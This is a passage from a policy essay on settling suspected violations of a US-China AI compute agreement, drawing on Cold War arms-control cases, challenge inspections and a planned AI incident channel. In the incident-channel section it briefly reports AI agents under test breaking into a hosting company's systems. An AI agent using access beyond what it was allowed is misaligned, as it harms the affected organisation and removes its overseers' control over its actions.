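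In 1973 American satellites showed the Soviets building silos of a new design in their missile fields. New launch silos would have broken the agreement, but the Soviets said these were protected control centres for launching existing missiles. The two sides discussed them for several years while American intelligence kept watching, and by 1977 the United States had accepted the explanation. The Americans also complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles during tests. The Soviets stopped soon afterwards, without having to admit a violation.

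The commission was much less successful with a large radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help run a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space.

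Private talks did not resolve the matter. In 1985 the United States formally called the radar a violation, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, compared the commission to the "memory hole" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where officials dispose of inconvenient documents. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of American congressmen visit. They found an unfinished building and could not be certain of its purpose. The Soviets halted construction the next month, but their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not publicly admit that the radar broke the treaty until October 1989. The Soviets then dismantled it. Soviet records suggest that officials had known the site was illegal and had chosen it largely because building on permafrost farther north would have cost more.

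The dispute took six years and did not lead to war. American officials were right about the violation, although the motive was less alarming than some had feared. They could wait because satellites could watch the building, construction took years, and one radar would not have given the Soviet Union a working missile defence. The United States also had leverage, since it refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. Officials investigating a training run would have few of these advantages. Nobody can watch its progress from space, and it may finish within weeks.

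Baker and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Krass that recommends a commission of experts dedicated to preserving the agreement. Such experts should be good at clearing up misunderstandings, but they might be reluctant to report that the other side is cheating. The commission's successes also depended on outside evidence. The Soviet explanation for the silos became convincing only as American intelligence learned more about them.

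### One bomb, two sets of instruments

American estimates of Soviet nuclear yields had relied on a formula suited to the rock in Nevada, and settling the dispute over those yields required a better measurement. In 1988 the two governments carried out a Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

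The Americans preferred to measure the explosion with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. The measurement did not depend on the hundreds of kilometres of rock between a bomb and a distant seismic station. Suppose the cable gave 120 kilotons and the old seismic formula gave 300. Dividing the old estimates for similar tests at that site by 2.5 would correct the bias, though a correction based on one explosion would still have some uncertainty.

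In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed. The experiment was only part of the reason. Many seismologists had already argued that the American estimates were too high, and relations had improved enough for each country to let the other's scientists attend one of its nuclear tests.

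China and the United States could do something similar with data centres. Each could run an agreed set of jobs while both sides recorded the power use, network traffic and results. Before anyone made an accusation, a joint trial could reveal that a company reached only 35% utilisation where the monitor had assumed 50%.

Data centres are less dependable test subjects than rock, because operators can change how a data centre behaves. A company that could reach 50% utilisation might deliberately run at 35% during the trial. If the monitor then accepted 35% as normal, the company could go back to running at 50%, finish its declared work in 70% of the time and use the other 30% for secret training. The trial would therefore have to measure both the performance the operator gets from the hardware and the best that independent engineers could get from it.

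### A right that nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its parties a much stronger right than the consultative commission did. Any party can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

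The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The host can protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, which is reasonable in a chemical factory but would make a visit to a data centre much less useful.

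No state is known to have requested such an inspection. The right to request one may still deter cheating, but the absence of requests is not good evidence that it does. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, as the United States did after the Yinhe search. The accused state could also respond with a request of its own. Governments have generally preferred to ask questions privately, so the first challenge inspection would now be a dramatic event, which gives states another reason not to request one.

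The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bases its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes the voting rule. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft gives the host less time than the convention does, requiring it to open the site within 24 hours of approval. Until the site opens, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it.

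The draft also allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country. If the two governments used most of these routinely, a request would be less of an insult, and inspectors would learn what ordinary data centres look like. The governments should still save a few inspections for real suspicions. The simplest improvement to the voting rule would be to let an inspection proceed unless both governments agreed to stop it, though neither may want to sign a treaty that lets its rival insist on an inspection.

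### Who would judge the evidence

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body would collect the evidence and pass all of it to the American and Chinese governments. Each government, rather than a neutral court, would then assess whether the 30,000 chips indicated a violation. Analysts in both countries could check the original readings for errors. But the two governments would not have to agree, and when the Council decides by consensus, the suspected government could block the decision.

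The technical body would have more power over declared chips. If it decided that its methods could not verify well enough how chips were being used, the operator would have to turn them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The draft does not require proof of a violation for this. A data centre with faulty meters might therefore have to close quickly, while a suspected secret site could stay open because one government objected to an inspection.

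The draft takes another rule from the ABM Treaty, one that forbids each party to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Under this rule, the United States could object to a roof built to conceal heat without first having to prove what was under it.

Plan A leaves serious disputes largely to the two presidents. They may have to settle the most serious ones under any agreement, but they are poor judges of chip inventories. A joint panel of engineers could at least tell them which facts both sides accepted, as the scientists did in 1988. The panel's members would still work for rival governments, so they would quite likely issue a split report.

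### What an incident channel could do

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (September 2026) announced a planned US-China channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an American adviser on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. Kyle Chan, another American expert cited in the article, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

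Prompt warnings between governments could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If similar agents broke into a Chinese data centre, Beijing might think the United States had begun sabotaging its AI projects. A prompt American warning would give Beijing another explanation, which technical records could then help to support. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the US-China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

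The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked this way during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Soviet commanders could see American aircraft leaving carriers. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders that the aircraft were flying to investigate the attack.

The two governments could use an AI channel to give similar notice of innocent events that might look suspicious, such as moving 2,000 chips to a new building. The notice would have to reach the analysts, unlike Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch, which never reached the Russian radar crews. The channel could also carry the first question about the 30,000 missing chips and China's answer. The United States could not use it to check whether the answer was true, because neither government has announced any right to inspect or any duty to share records.

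The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident was, whereas the US and Chinese governments have published no shared definition of an AI incident. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular tests of a channel between them, and calls about minor incidents, would help build that habit and might also show whether a shared definition worked. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, depending on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

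### Time for a cheat

A cheating state can use every question and visit to gain time. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained in the 1980s that Americans were quibbling over the legal details of Soviet violations and ignoring what had happened to American military strength. Delay is a more serious problem for compute than it was for a radar, because a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit in about three days. In the five weeks before the inspectors found the false records, it could perform $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twelve times the limit.

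Acting sooner would not necessarily stop the run, because at the start the United States would know only that 30,000 chips were missing. It would not know whether a secret cluster existed, let alone which building to sabotage. The investigation is partly an effort to find where action could help.

Governments can also shorten the delay. American intelligence could look for the cluster while diplomats waited for an answer, and inspectors could start choosing chips as soon as the first records arrived. The agreement could set a deadline for each reply and treat a missed deadline as a violation in itself.

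Whether the remaining delay is tolerable depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that already existed at the time, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The secret cluster would do two to three times as much computing in its five weeks. That would be a serious violation, but with 2025 methods it probably wouldn't be decisive on its own.

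Suppose a decisive model needs $10^{26}$ FLOP. The secret cluster would take about 290 days to train it. If the monitors took 60 days to notice the gap, the investigation took 35 and penalties took another 60 to have any effect, the United States would still have more than four months left. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed tenfold, the run would take only 29 days and finish before anyone noticed that the chips were missing. Scher and colleagues' restrictions on AI research are meant to prevent such improvements. Without them, even an excellent procedure for settling suspicions could become too slow within a few years.
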